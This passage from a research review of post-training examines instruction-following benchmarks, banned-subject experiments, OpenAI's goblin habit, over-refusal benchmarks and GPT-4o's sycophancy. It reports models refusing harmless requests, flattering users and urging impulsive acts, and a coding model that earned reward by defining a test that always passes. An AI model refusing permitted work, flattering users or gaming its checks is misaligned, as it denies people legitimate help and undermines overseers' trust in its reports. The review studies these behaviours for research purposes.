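Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this with a preference reward model. An answer that satisfied the constraints earned a bonus if the reward model also scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. The judge's approval almost returned to its earlier level, but most of the improvement on new constraints disappeared. The run with the reward model also used different training settings, so the reward model may not have caused all of that decline.

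Preference training can use the same checks. In a separate experiment, the researchers paired answers that met every constraint with answers that broke at least one, and trained on these pairs with DPO. They compared this with RLVR on the same prompts:

| Starting model and method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, then DPO on constraints | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| SFT model, then RLVR on constraints | 85.8% | 28.6% |
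| DPO model, then more DPO on constraints | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| DPO model, then RLVR on constraints | 89.7% | 30.6% |

RLVR led by 9 to 10 points on familiar constraints but by only 1 to 3 on new ones. With 300 prompts, a lead of 1.3 points is a difference of four prompts, so RLVR's advantage on new constraints is uncertain in this experiment. The comparison gives little reason to think that preference training with accurate labels is inherently worse at carrying over to new constraints.

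In another part of IFBench, the model sees a finished answer and has to rewrite it to meet a constraint, rather than receiving the task and the constraint together. After RLVR on single requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7% when it only had to rewrite and 45.9% when it had to do the task and meet the constraint at once. Many of its failures on the combined test therefore came from having to do both, not from an inability to meet the constraint. A version trained directly from the pretrained Qwen model scored lower on rewriting (50%) than on the combined test (55.8%).

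That version also shows that a model doesn't need earlier preference training to handle new constraints. Applying RLVR directly to pretrained Llama, Qwen and OLMo models produced IFBench scores of 47% to 54%, compared with 45% to 46% for models that had already been through post-training. The models without earlier post-training could write out their reasoning at much greater length, which may explain their higher scores.

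These scores come from models that developers have since replaced. But a year later, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still used IFBench alongside IFEval as the harder benchmark.

### Instructions that contradict a habit

An instruction can also be easy to carry out but go against what the model was trained to do. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, contains 1,012 such items, half in English and half in Chinese. The items reverse common conventions in fine-tuning data. Some ask for code without comments, or for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Others give the model a set of easy questions and tell it to get a certain number wrong.

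Another type presents a flawed question. A factory has two workshops that assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must say how many they assemble in 20 days. The correct answer is 1,520, but the options are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. A good answer points out that none of the options is right.

The table shows English scores for some of the models. A "thinking" model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

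| Model | All items | Deliberately wrong answers | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 75.7 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 73.7 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 32.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.2 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 40.3 | 21.9 | 34.8 |

The non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth here, so a model that follows ordinary constraints well may not follow unusual ones well. Thinking generally helped, including for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, which can answer with or without it. Doubao's weights were the same in both modes, so extra computation while answering was enough to overcome part of the habit.

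The thinking version of Qwen3-235B was much better at giving wrong answers on request but much worse at rejecting flawed questions. These tasks require nearly opposite behaviour, since the first rewards doing exactly what the user asked and the second rewards answering outside the choices the user offered. The overall score therefore doesn't measure a single ability to break habits.

The individual mistakes also have different causes. In one item, a cup full of water weighs 150 grams, and 100 grams after two thirds of the water is poured out. Claude 4 Opus correctly worked out that the empty cup weighs 75 grams, noticed that this was not among the options, and chose 45 grams anyway. It clearly had the capability, so the mistake looks like a habit. So does Doubao-Seed-1.6's mistake of answering five easy questions correctly when told to get only one right. But when Claude was told to put exactly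 three typos in a sentence and put in four, it had broken the habit of writing correctly and failed at counting.

Sampling more answers fixed most of the failures. The developers generated up to 32 answers per item and kept the highest-scoring one. With 32 answers, four of the five models tested reached or came close to an average of 90. The sampling test therefore indicates that the models could already do most of the benchmark's tasks.

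That standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will usually pass. Some successes may be luck on items that ask for an exact number of mistakes. The unlocking test, which gives the model a few examples in the prompt and a single attempt, would be stricter.

*Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to conventions learned in supervised fine-tuning. This is plausible, but it tested finished assistants and did not compare models before and after each stage of training. Preference training could strengthen the same conventions if judges prefer tidy lists and correct answers. Pretraining probably contributes too, since most published text is spelled correctly.

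Developers would not want models to follow every instruction of this kind, even if they could make them do so. A teacher's request for wrong quiz answers and a prompt to act as an incompetent doctor both call for false statements, but the second is harmful. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested harmful medical prompts like this on five health and mental-health evaluations. The comparison model's average score fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell less, from 0.46 to 0.34. A prompt to act as a careful, helpful doctor raised both models' scores by about 0.09.

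So training made the model harder to push towards bad advice without making it less responsive to good instructions. These prompts don't show whether it would also become less willing to write wrong answers for the teacher's quiz.

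## Why do models bring up a subject they were told to avoid?

In a 2024 experiment, an open chat model mentioned a subject just as often when it was told to avoid it as when it wasn't. Models fail partly because the instruction has to name the subject, which makes related words more likely. But in the one model where a researcher has counted the failures, this priming could explain only about a quarter of them. More often, the model already had a strong tendency to use the forbidden word, and the instruction did too little to counter it.

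### How a ban can work against itself

During pretraining, a model learns that documents return to things they have already mentioned. A page that mentions sheep once is more likely than other pages to mention them later, or to mention wool and fields. The instruction "do not mention sheep" puts the word into the text that the model is continuing, which would normally make the word more likely to appear again. To obey, the model has to counteract that effect. It also can't ignore the forbidden subject, because it has to recognise what the subject includes. For example, a chatbot told to avoid American universities has to recognise Stanford as one of them.

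This conflict arises when the ban is in the prompt and so names the subject, as it did when OpenAI told its coding agent Codex not to talk about goblins. Such a ban applies only to conversations that contain it, and a developer can lift it by deleting a sentence. A developer could instead train the model to avoid the subject by rewarding replies that leave it out. The conversation would then not have to name the subject, but lifting the ban would take more training.

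Who raises the subject also matters. If a user asks about Stanford, the ban conflicts with the model's tendency to answer questions. If the user asks about British universities and the model brings up Stanford unprompted, the more likely cause is its association between Stanford and universities. A model might follow the ban in one of these cases but not in the other.

### The Pink Elephant experiment

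Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, tested whether preference training could teach a model to obey such bans. They call the forbidden subject the pink elephant and the subject the model should discuss instead the grey elephant. Training a separate model to avoid each forbidden subject would have cost too much, so they tried to teach a general rule: avoid whatever the prompt forbids. They built the training data in four steps:

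1. GPT-4 proposed everyday topics and about 2,500 pairs of close alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas, which the researchers checked by hand.
2. A second model, StableBeluga2-70B, wrote dialogues that began with one member of a pair and drifted towards the other, until the chatbot mentioned the forbidden one.
3. The same model criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to return to the permitted subject.
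4. The researchers filtered out faulty examples, such as revised replies that still mentioned the forbidden subject.

This produced 162,000 dialogues. The researchers then trained with DPO, using the revised reply as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. They started from OpenHermes, a pair of chat models that other developers had made from Llama 2 by supervised fine-tuning.

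To test each model, the researchers had it write a new final reply to held-out dialogues, once with a ban in the prompt and once without. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the forbidden subject. On a sample of 200 replies, its verdicts matched one researcher's 98.5% of the time and another's 94.5% of the time.

| Model | Mentions without the ban | Mentions with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
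| OpenHermes-7B after the special training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after the special training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Models with ordinary chat training followed the ban poorly. It made no difference to how often OpenHermes-13B mentioned the subject, and may have led the smaller model to mention it slightly more often. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, which was trained with RLHF, the ban removed only a quarter of the mentions. GPT-4 did much better, but it differed from the others in too many ways for the table to show why.

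Some of the failures suggest that the model had registered the ban but did not act on it in time. When a user asked directly about the forbidden subject, the original OpenHermes models sometimes answered, then apologised and said they were not allowed to discuss it.

The special training more than halved the mentions, and it worked for pairs of subjects that the model had never trained on, although a single name might have appeared in training as part of a different pair. Without a ban, the trained models mentioned the subjects as often as before, so they had learned to follow the instruction rather than avoid those subjects in general. Their scores on general benchmarks barely changed. This is an improvement by the transfer test, and it counts against the view that preference training can only suppress particular behaviour that trainers have already seen. The transfer was fairly narrow,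 though, because the test dialogues came from the same process as the training data, and Castricato and colleagues left bans on several subjects at once to future work.

The larger model still mentioned the forbidden subject in 15% of replies, nearly half its original rate. Some of these mentions may have been harmless. GPT-4 checked for any direct or indirect mention, so a polite refusal such as "I can't answer questions about American universities" could count as a failure. The test set contained both direct questions and dialogues where the model could easily have avoided the subject, but the paper gives only a combined rate, so we can't tell which kind led to more mentions.

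### What happens when other text follows the ban

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for a parallel with human psychology. People who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more, which psychologists call ironic rebound. One explanation is that people have to keep the thought in mind to check that they aren't having it. The effect tends to be worse when people are busy with something else.

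The researchers built 5,000 prompts from templates. Each contained a topic and a ban on one common noun, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. In one, the task was to write about farm animals without using the word "sheep", and the distracting text was about cows and pigs. The distracting text was either related to the topic, grammatical but almost empty of content, or repetitive. They then measured the probability of the banned word coming next in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to two models with 20 billion parameters.

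They defined the rebound as

rebound = log₂ p(word after this much text) − average log₂ p(word after the longest texts)

In most of the models, the banned word was more likely soon after the ban than after the longest distracting texts. The rebound measures this difference in bits. If the word's probability is one in 1,250 just after the ban and one in 10,000 after the longest texts, it is eight times as likely just after the ban, which is a rebound of three bits. Text related to the topic produced the strongest rebound, and repetitive text the weakest. According to the paper's summary, longer distracting texts also strengthen the rebound, but this is hard to reconcile with the definition, which makes the average rebound zero after the longest texts.

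To look for a cause, Mann and colleagues switched off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. About 27% of the model's more than 1,000 heads made the banned word more likely, and 30% made it less likely. Most of these effects were tiny, and 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The strongest of these heads were in layers 12 to 17 of 32, while the earliest layers tended to suppress the word. This resembles the earlier finding that some components of a model support the preferred answer while others work against it. The test was not repeated on the other eight models.

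The study's main weakness is its choice of baseline. A sentence such as "I like sheep" would probably also make the word "sheep" more likely, and the effect would fade as other text followed. Without a comparison prompt that mentions the word but doesn't forbid it, we can't tell how much of the rebound came from the ban.

The study measured probabilities, and a word that becomes eight times as likely may still almost never appear. At least five of the nine models, including GPT-2 and Bloom, are base models. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest, showed little or no rebound, and in some conditions the effect reversed. The researchers suggest that its training data or architecture could explain this, but they did not test it.

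### Does a banned subject stay active inside the model?

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared five versions of requests such as "Describe an arctic environment." They left the first version unchanged, asked the model to include a white bear in the second, and told it not to mention one in the third. The fourth version banned the animal by description, as a large white mammal of the Arctic, and the fifth banned something unrelated, such as flowers. The full set covered 17 concepts and 136 requests.

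The researchers trained linear probes to detect each concept in the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B. The concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, harder when the prompt banned it, and much harder when the prompt didn't mention it. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B showed the same order with bans that described the concept without naming it. Overall, a ban did not make the concept more active than a request to discuss it, so the study did not find the strongest version of the human effect. However, a few attention heads directed more attention to the concept's words under a ban.

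Traces of a banned concept in a model's internal states are not very surprising, because the model has just read the ban. When the researchers averaged the internal states over the whole prompt, the concept stayed easy to detect in nearly every layer, but that average includes the words of the ban. At the last token, the difference between banned and absent concepts was greatest in layer 3 and shrank in later layers. A model also needs some record of what it must avoid, so these traces may help it comply. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis can't show whether the traces help or hinder compliance.

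The model's texts show little sign of a backfire. The model named the concept in 10% of its texts when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt banned it. The zero may be partly an artefact, because the study excluded outputs that broke the ban from its analyses of banned concepts. Texts written under a ban were still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than texts written without one, by 0.012 on a measure of similarity. For example, when told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about safety planning and psychiatric care.

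Much larger models show a similar order. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method that finds, for each word, the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. The pattern matching a subject was strongest when the researchers told Claude to think about the subject, weaker when they told Claude not to, and much weaker still when they never mentioned it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same order in earlier Claude models. In a model that also processes images, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that the instruction "imagine" activated a concept more strongly than "do not think about" did for at least 95% of concepts in many of the later layers.

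These last three studies concern instructions about what to think about, which are harder to obey than instructions about what to say. Claude can have an active internal pattern for "orange" while copying a sentence about a painting with no fruit in it, so an active pattern doesn't mean that the model will mention the subject.

### Priming or weak suppression?

Testing whether bans cause mentions requires comparing answers to the same request with and without the ban. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer, such as the capital of France. The ban read "Do not use the word" followed by that answer, and the model answered 16 times for each prompt that included the ban.

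| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that used it despite the ban |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% |
| 20% to 40% | 14% |
| 40% to 60% | 21% |
| 60% to 80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

The ban failed more often when the word was more likely before the ban. Rana then examined the 624 prompts where the model's most likely answer contained the banned word. In 27% of them, the ban had made the word more likely, as expected from priming. In 40%, the ban had lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not by enough to keep it out of the answer. In the remaining 33%, the ban had lowered the probability by 10 points or less, or left it unchanged. The ban also raised the word's probability in 13% of the prompts where the model avoided the word, so priming often doesn't cause a visible failure.

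Banning a word lowered its probability much more when the word was already likely. For words with a probability of at least 80%, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 90 percentage points in successes and 19 in failures. The two groups were about equal in size, so the overall average fall was about 56 points. For words below 20%, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 2 points in the 942 successes but raised it by 41 points in the 62 failures, so the overall average hardly changed.

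This suggests that banning a subject that would seldom come up anyway may be of little use to a developer. But the banned word was always the best answer to the question, even when the model was unlikely to give it, so the experiment can't show what happens when a ban concerns something unrelated to the conversation. One-word answers also leave a model little room to talk around the subject.

Rana also tested a popular explanation, that the model attends to the forbidden word and overlooks the "do not". Attention to the word exceeded attention to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so it can't explain the difference between them. Failures differed from successes in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the feed-forward blocks (the neurons in each layer) pushed harder towards the word and the attention heads pushed against it less.

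Rana tested whether these layers mattered by replacing the internal state in one late layer with the state from the same question without the ban. This made the banned word more likely where the model had obeyed and less likely where it had failed. In those failures, the ban had apparently made the word more likely. The sample overstates how common this priming is because it drew equally from all five probability ranges. Priming was typical of failures in the lowest range, and those failures were rare overall.

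Mann and colleagues found the most influential heads in the middle layers, but they studied a different model and measured a different point in the text. Both findings could be right if middle layers carry the word forward and late layers determine whether it appears. Rana worked alone and studied one model, and reran every experiment for the current version, which corrects several errors in the first.

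### How well newer models obey

The card game Taboo is a demanding test because players must describe a word without using the words that most naturally describe it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, gave two open models 194 Italian cards, each with a target word and a list of forbidden words. When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, at most 34% of the descriptions happened to avoid them all. When the prompt included the list and an instruction to avoid related forms too, 91% of descriptions from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 complied. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figure was 97% when it reasoned before answering and 72% when it didn't.

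Reasoning also helped models break habits on *Inverse IFEval*. When certain words are banned, a model can mention them in its reasoning and still leave them out of its answer.

Candussio and colleagues also tried to stop Gemma from using the forbidden words without naming them. They found internal features associated with the words and steered the model away from those features as it wrote. About 56% of the resulting descriptions complied, far fewer than when the prompt listed the words. This steering was fairly crude, but the result is a reason to doubt that naming the forbidden words is the main problem. Software that blocked the words during writing worked best for Gemma, with 96% to 98% of descriptions complying.

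Blocking works for words but much less well for subjects, since a model can still discuss Stanford as "a famous university near San Francisco". In the game Taboo, a good player talks about the subject without using the forbidden words, so high compliance there doesn't show that the same models would avoid a forbidden subject.

None of these studies measures how often the strongest assistants of 2026 mention a banned subject. Even a low rate would be noticeable in long use. If a model broke a ban in 1% of its replies, and each reply were independent, it would have a 63% chance of mentioning the subject at least once in 100 replies.

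### Bans trained into the weights

All the bans in these experiments were in prompts, so the studies don't directly support the idea that training a model to avoid a subject makes it bring the subject up in unrelated conversation. Castricato and colleagues did train a model to obey bans, but each ban still had to name its subject in the prompt.

If RLHF always favors replies that avoid a subject, the model should mention it less on prompts like those in training, but not necessarily on others. For example, training on chat conversations might not reduce mentions in computer code. Anthropic's harmlessness training on chat left a similar gap when the model worked as an agent. These remaining mentions would look like the banned subject coming back, even though the training had not caused them.

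To tell the two apart, researchers could train one copy of a model to avoid a subject and a second copy on the same prompts with preferences unrelated to it. They would then count how often each copy mentions the subject in conversations about other things. If the subject normally appears once in 10,000 replies and avoidance training doubled that rate, 100,000 replies from each copy would contain about 10 and 20 mentions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A convincing test would need several hundred thousand replies from each copy, or a subject that comes up more often.

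## Why do rewarded habits and trained refusals spread beyond their setting?

A reward scores whole answers in particular situations, but training changes weights that the model uses in every situation. A habit rewarded in one situation can therefore appear in others, as when ChatGPT began to mention goblins. Models also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and they can learn to agree too readily with users. These effects change what models tend to do rather than what they can do, but they contradict the idea that RLHF only suppresses bad behaviour its trainers already know about.

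### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces a verbal habit through several of the company's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI checked these words only because a safety researcher had come across a few of them. The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for the cause.

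"Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The parts of its system prompt that OpenAI published include an instruction to use playful language but no mention of creatures. The remaining third of the "goblin" mentions came from conversations without the personality.

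OpenAI then compared answers that used the word "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that used neither, on the same reinforcement learning tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common under the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, while remaining much rarer there. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers containing creature words rose from 1% to 4%, the share of other answers containing them might rise from 0.02% to 0.08%. Training would produce this pattern if it added the same amount to a word's score in every context, because that multiplies any small probability by about the same factor. OpenAI did not report what changed inside the model, so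 this is only one possible explanation.

OpenAI also describes a loop that could spread the habit further:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on them makes the word more common still.

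Once an answer containing a rewarded habit becomes a training example, a model can learn the habit from it without the original reward. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

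OpenAI therefore added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the instruction appeared twice and became public on GitHub shortly before OpenAI explained it.

### What the case shows

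Earlier training had encouraged the creature words, and the Codex instruction banning them was a line in a prompt, which OpenAI told users how to remove. The instruction therefore doesn't show that RLHF failed to suppress a subject. Naming the creatures might also have prompted a few mentions, as other bans in prompts sometimes do, but OpenAI published no figures on how well the instruction worked.

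The case is good evidence that reinforcement learning strengthened a habit and that the habit spread beyond its setting. But it is OpenAI's own account, and it includes neither the underlying data nor a comparison run without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI also doesn't say whether that reward came from human comparisons, so we can't be sure that this was RLHF in the strict sense.

The audit also doesn't prove that the reward favoured the creature words themselves, because answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways. If 3% of playful answers and 1% of plain ones mention goblins, a reward for playfulness alone could make goblins up to three times as common.

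A judge model's bias towards particular words can be enough to cause reward hacking. In a controlled experiment, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a judge such a bias and trained other models to maximise its scores. On both datasets, the biased judge's scores kept rising while the scores without the bias fell or levelled off.

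### When a habit stays in its setting

Rewarded or imitated habits don't always spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblin habit in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Every training example had the same system prompt and an answer that mentioned a goblin. They then counted goblin mentions under that prompt and under others.

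The table shows the results of training a model under one of three system prompts, with or without an earlier round of goblin training that used no system prompt.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a system prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Models trained on the habit under a particular prompt showed it almost only under that prompt, unless they had already learned it without one. The opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, used alone, also confined the habit well. These results make the loop in OpenAI's account more important, because if creature words entered GPT-5.5's general fine-tuning data, the model may have learned them as part of its ordinary way of answering.

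Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that training changes this persona if the training prompt resembles the default, but otherwise changes something more local. To test this, they measured before training how far each prompt moved the model's internal states from their default. Across 15 prompts and four habits, the further a prompt moved these states, the less the habit tended to spread, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The goblin habit spread widely when the training prompt was simply "You are a helpful assistant".

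In a further experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems, with a program grading its answers. Because the grading program was faulty, the model could also earn full reward by defining its own test function that always passed. It never did this in their tests before training. After training under a prompt about being an expert programmer, it cheated in 50% of its answers under that prompt and in 54% under a prompt that told it not to cheat.

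The usual KL penalty stopped the cheating but removed most of the gain in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues got a better result by penalising changes in how the model answered without a system prompt, while leaving it freer to change under the training prompt. Cheating fell to at most 0.2%, and accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 38.0% before training and 45.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The accuracy differences are uncertain because they varied between runs, but the drop in cheating is too large to be chance.

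### Refusals of harmless requests

Safety training can produce a similar problem within a single setting. A model trained to refuse harmful requests can also refuse harmless ones that contain the same words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this with 250 safe prompts, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" It also has 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones as little as possible, for instance by asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process.

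| Model | Safe prompts refused fully | Safe prompts refused partly | Unsafe prompts refused fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B chat, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violent or criminal acts in harmless contexts, such as killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. Removing the prompt more than halved its full refusals, so training was not the only cause.

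Röttger and colleagues suggest that the models had learned crude rules about individual words. If 97% of the requests containing "kill" in a safety dataset are harmful, refusing all of them is right 97% of the time, so training does little to teach the model the exceptions. Röttger and colleagues could not check this because the training data was not public. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which the model learns to refuse in response to harmless wording that accompanied harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that the refusal sentence in the training answers also contributes. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods reveal little about why correct safety labels still lead models to refuse harmless requests. Safety training often includes supervised examples of refusals as well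 as RLHF, so these results don't show how much of the problem comes from preference training.

XSTest, the original test, is now almost too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested current models on it in August. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused 0.4% of the safe prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.8% and GPT-5 mini 2.8%. Developers have had three years to train against these prompts or similar ones. On OR-Bench-Hard, a harder set of harmless requests that look harmful, the models refused between 6.2% and 32.8%.

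Refusal rates also depend heavily on the subject. According to the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, it refused about 33% of the harmless ones, and the later Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. On RefusalBench's leaderboard, Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7's extra caution could not have improved the score on those prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 4% of the harmless prompts, but only 17% of the dual-use ones.

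However, some refusals from commercial models come from separate classifiers that developers run to block requests, rather than from trained habits. Jordan found that these classifiers caused most of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models can simulate environments in text, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 items (41%). All but three of these refusals cited restrictions on cyber content, which suggests a filter rather than the model's own judgement.

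A model can reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, most of them a few years old, and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they answered harmful ones unsafely. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did worse on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. Refusal rates varied less within model families than between them, which suggests that post-training is the main influence. Llama-3-8B treated a user's statement that they were proud to be Jewish as potentially discriminatory and refused to respond.

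### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong or unwise. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made this much worse, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

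The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no test that separated the changes' effects, so the ratings probably contributed but may not have been the main cause.

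OpenAI missed the problem in its tests before the release. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Such trials also count thumbs-up ratings, so this one partly measured the same approval that the new reward encouraged. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

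Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to the RLHF objective to work out when training has this effect. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in a share p of its answers. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that agree, and m₀ the average over those that correct the user. Then:

change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

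The share rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the model agrees 20% of the time and agreement adds half a point of reward, the share rises to 40% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.1. A model that agreed once in 10,000 answers would still agree fewer than three times in 10,000 at β = 0.5.

To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or objection. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sampling more answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised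 model it was compared with.

Agreement can also spread from correct answers to wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 exchanges in which a user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praised the answer. When the training used a system prompt, the model then confirmed wrong answers 67% of the time under that prompt and 46% under others. None of the training examples showed the model how to respond when the user made a mistake.

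### How one reward affects so many answers

In each of these cases, training strengthened something that was more common in approved answers. Because the reward applies to the whole answer, a high score makes all of its tokens more likely, including those that did not contribute to the score. Over many updates, the effect roughly cancels out for words that are equally common in good and bad answers. A word or an attitude that is more common in high-scoring answers keeps becoming more likely, whether or not it influenced the scores.

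The change then affects other prompts because the model uses the same weights for them. The KL penalty offers limited protection because it normally measures changes only on the training prompts. This is why adding a penalty on the model's default behaviour helped Zhao and colleagues. The same kind of transfer can be useful, as when rewarding good conduct in health conversations improved conduct on other subjects.

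The cases still differ in what went wrong. The goblins and the refusals of harmless requests came from training that failed to separate the behavior the developers wanted from features that happened to accompany it. With GPT-4o, some users probably preferred the agreeable answers, so the model may have learned their preferences correctly. If so, training on more ratings of the same kind would have made the problem worse.

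### Is a new habit a new ability?

None of this shows that RLHF improves reasoning. A pretrained model can already write "goblin", decline a request or tell a user that they are right. Shapira and colleagues likewise say of sycophancy that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create it, and they trace the bias to the reward.

The coding exploit comes closest to something new, because Zhao and colleagues never saw it in their tests of the original model. But the model must have written the exploit at least once by itself, or training could not have reinforced it. Writing a test function that always passes is also easy for a model that can already program. The behaviour may have been new by the likelihood test, but the model was probably capable of it before training.

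The claim that RLHF only suppresses known bad behaviour is harder to defend. OpenAI's trainers did not intend to teach the goblin habit or flattery, and they did not know that their rewards favoured them until users or staff noticed. The goblin habit, an unwanted propensity, even meets the transfer test, since it appeared on prompts where the reward had never applied.

A change in what a model tends to do can also look like a loss of ability in test results. On *GlobeBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 44.9% if its refusals were left out, but it scores about 26% when each refusal counts as a failure. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have completed the item.
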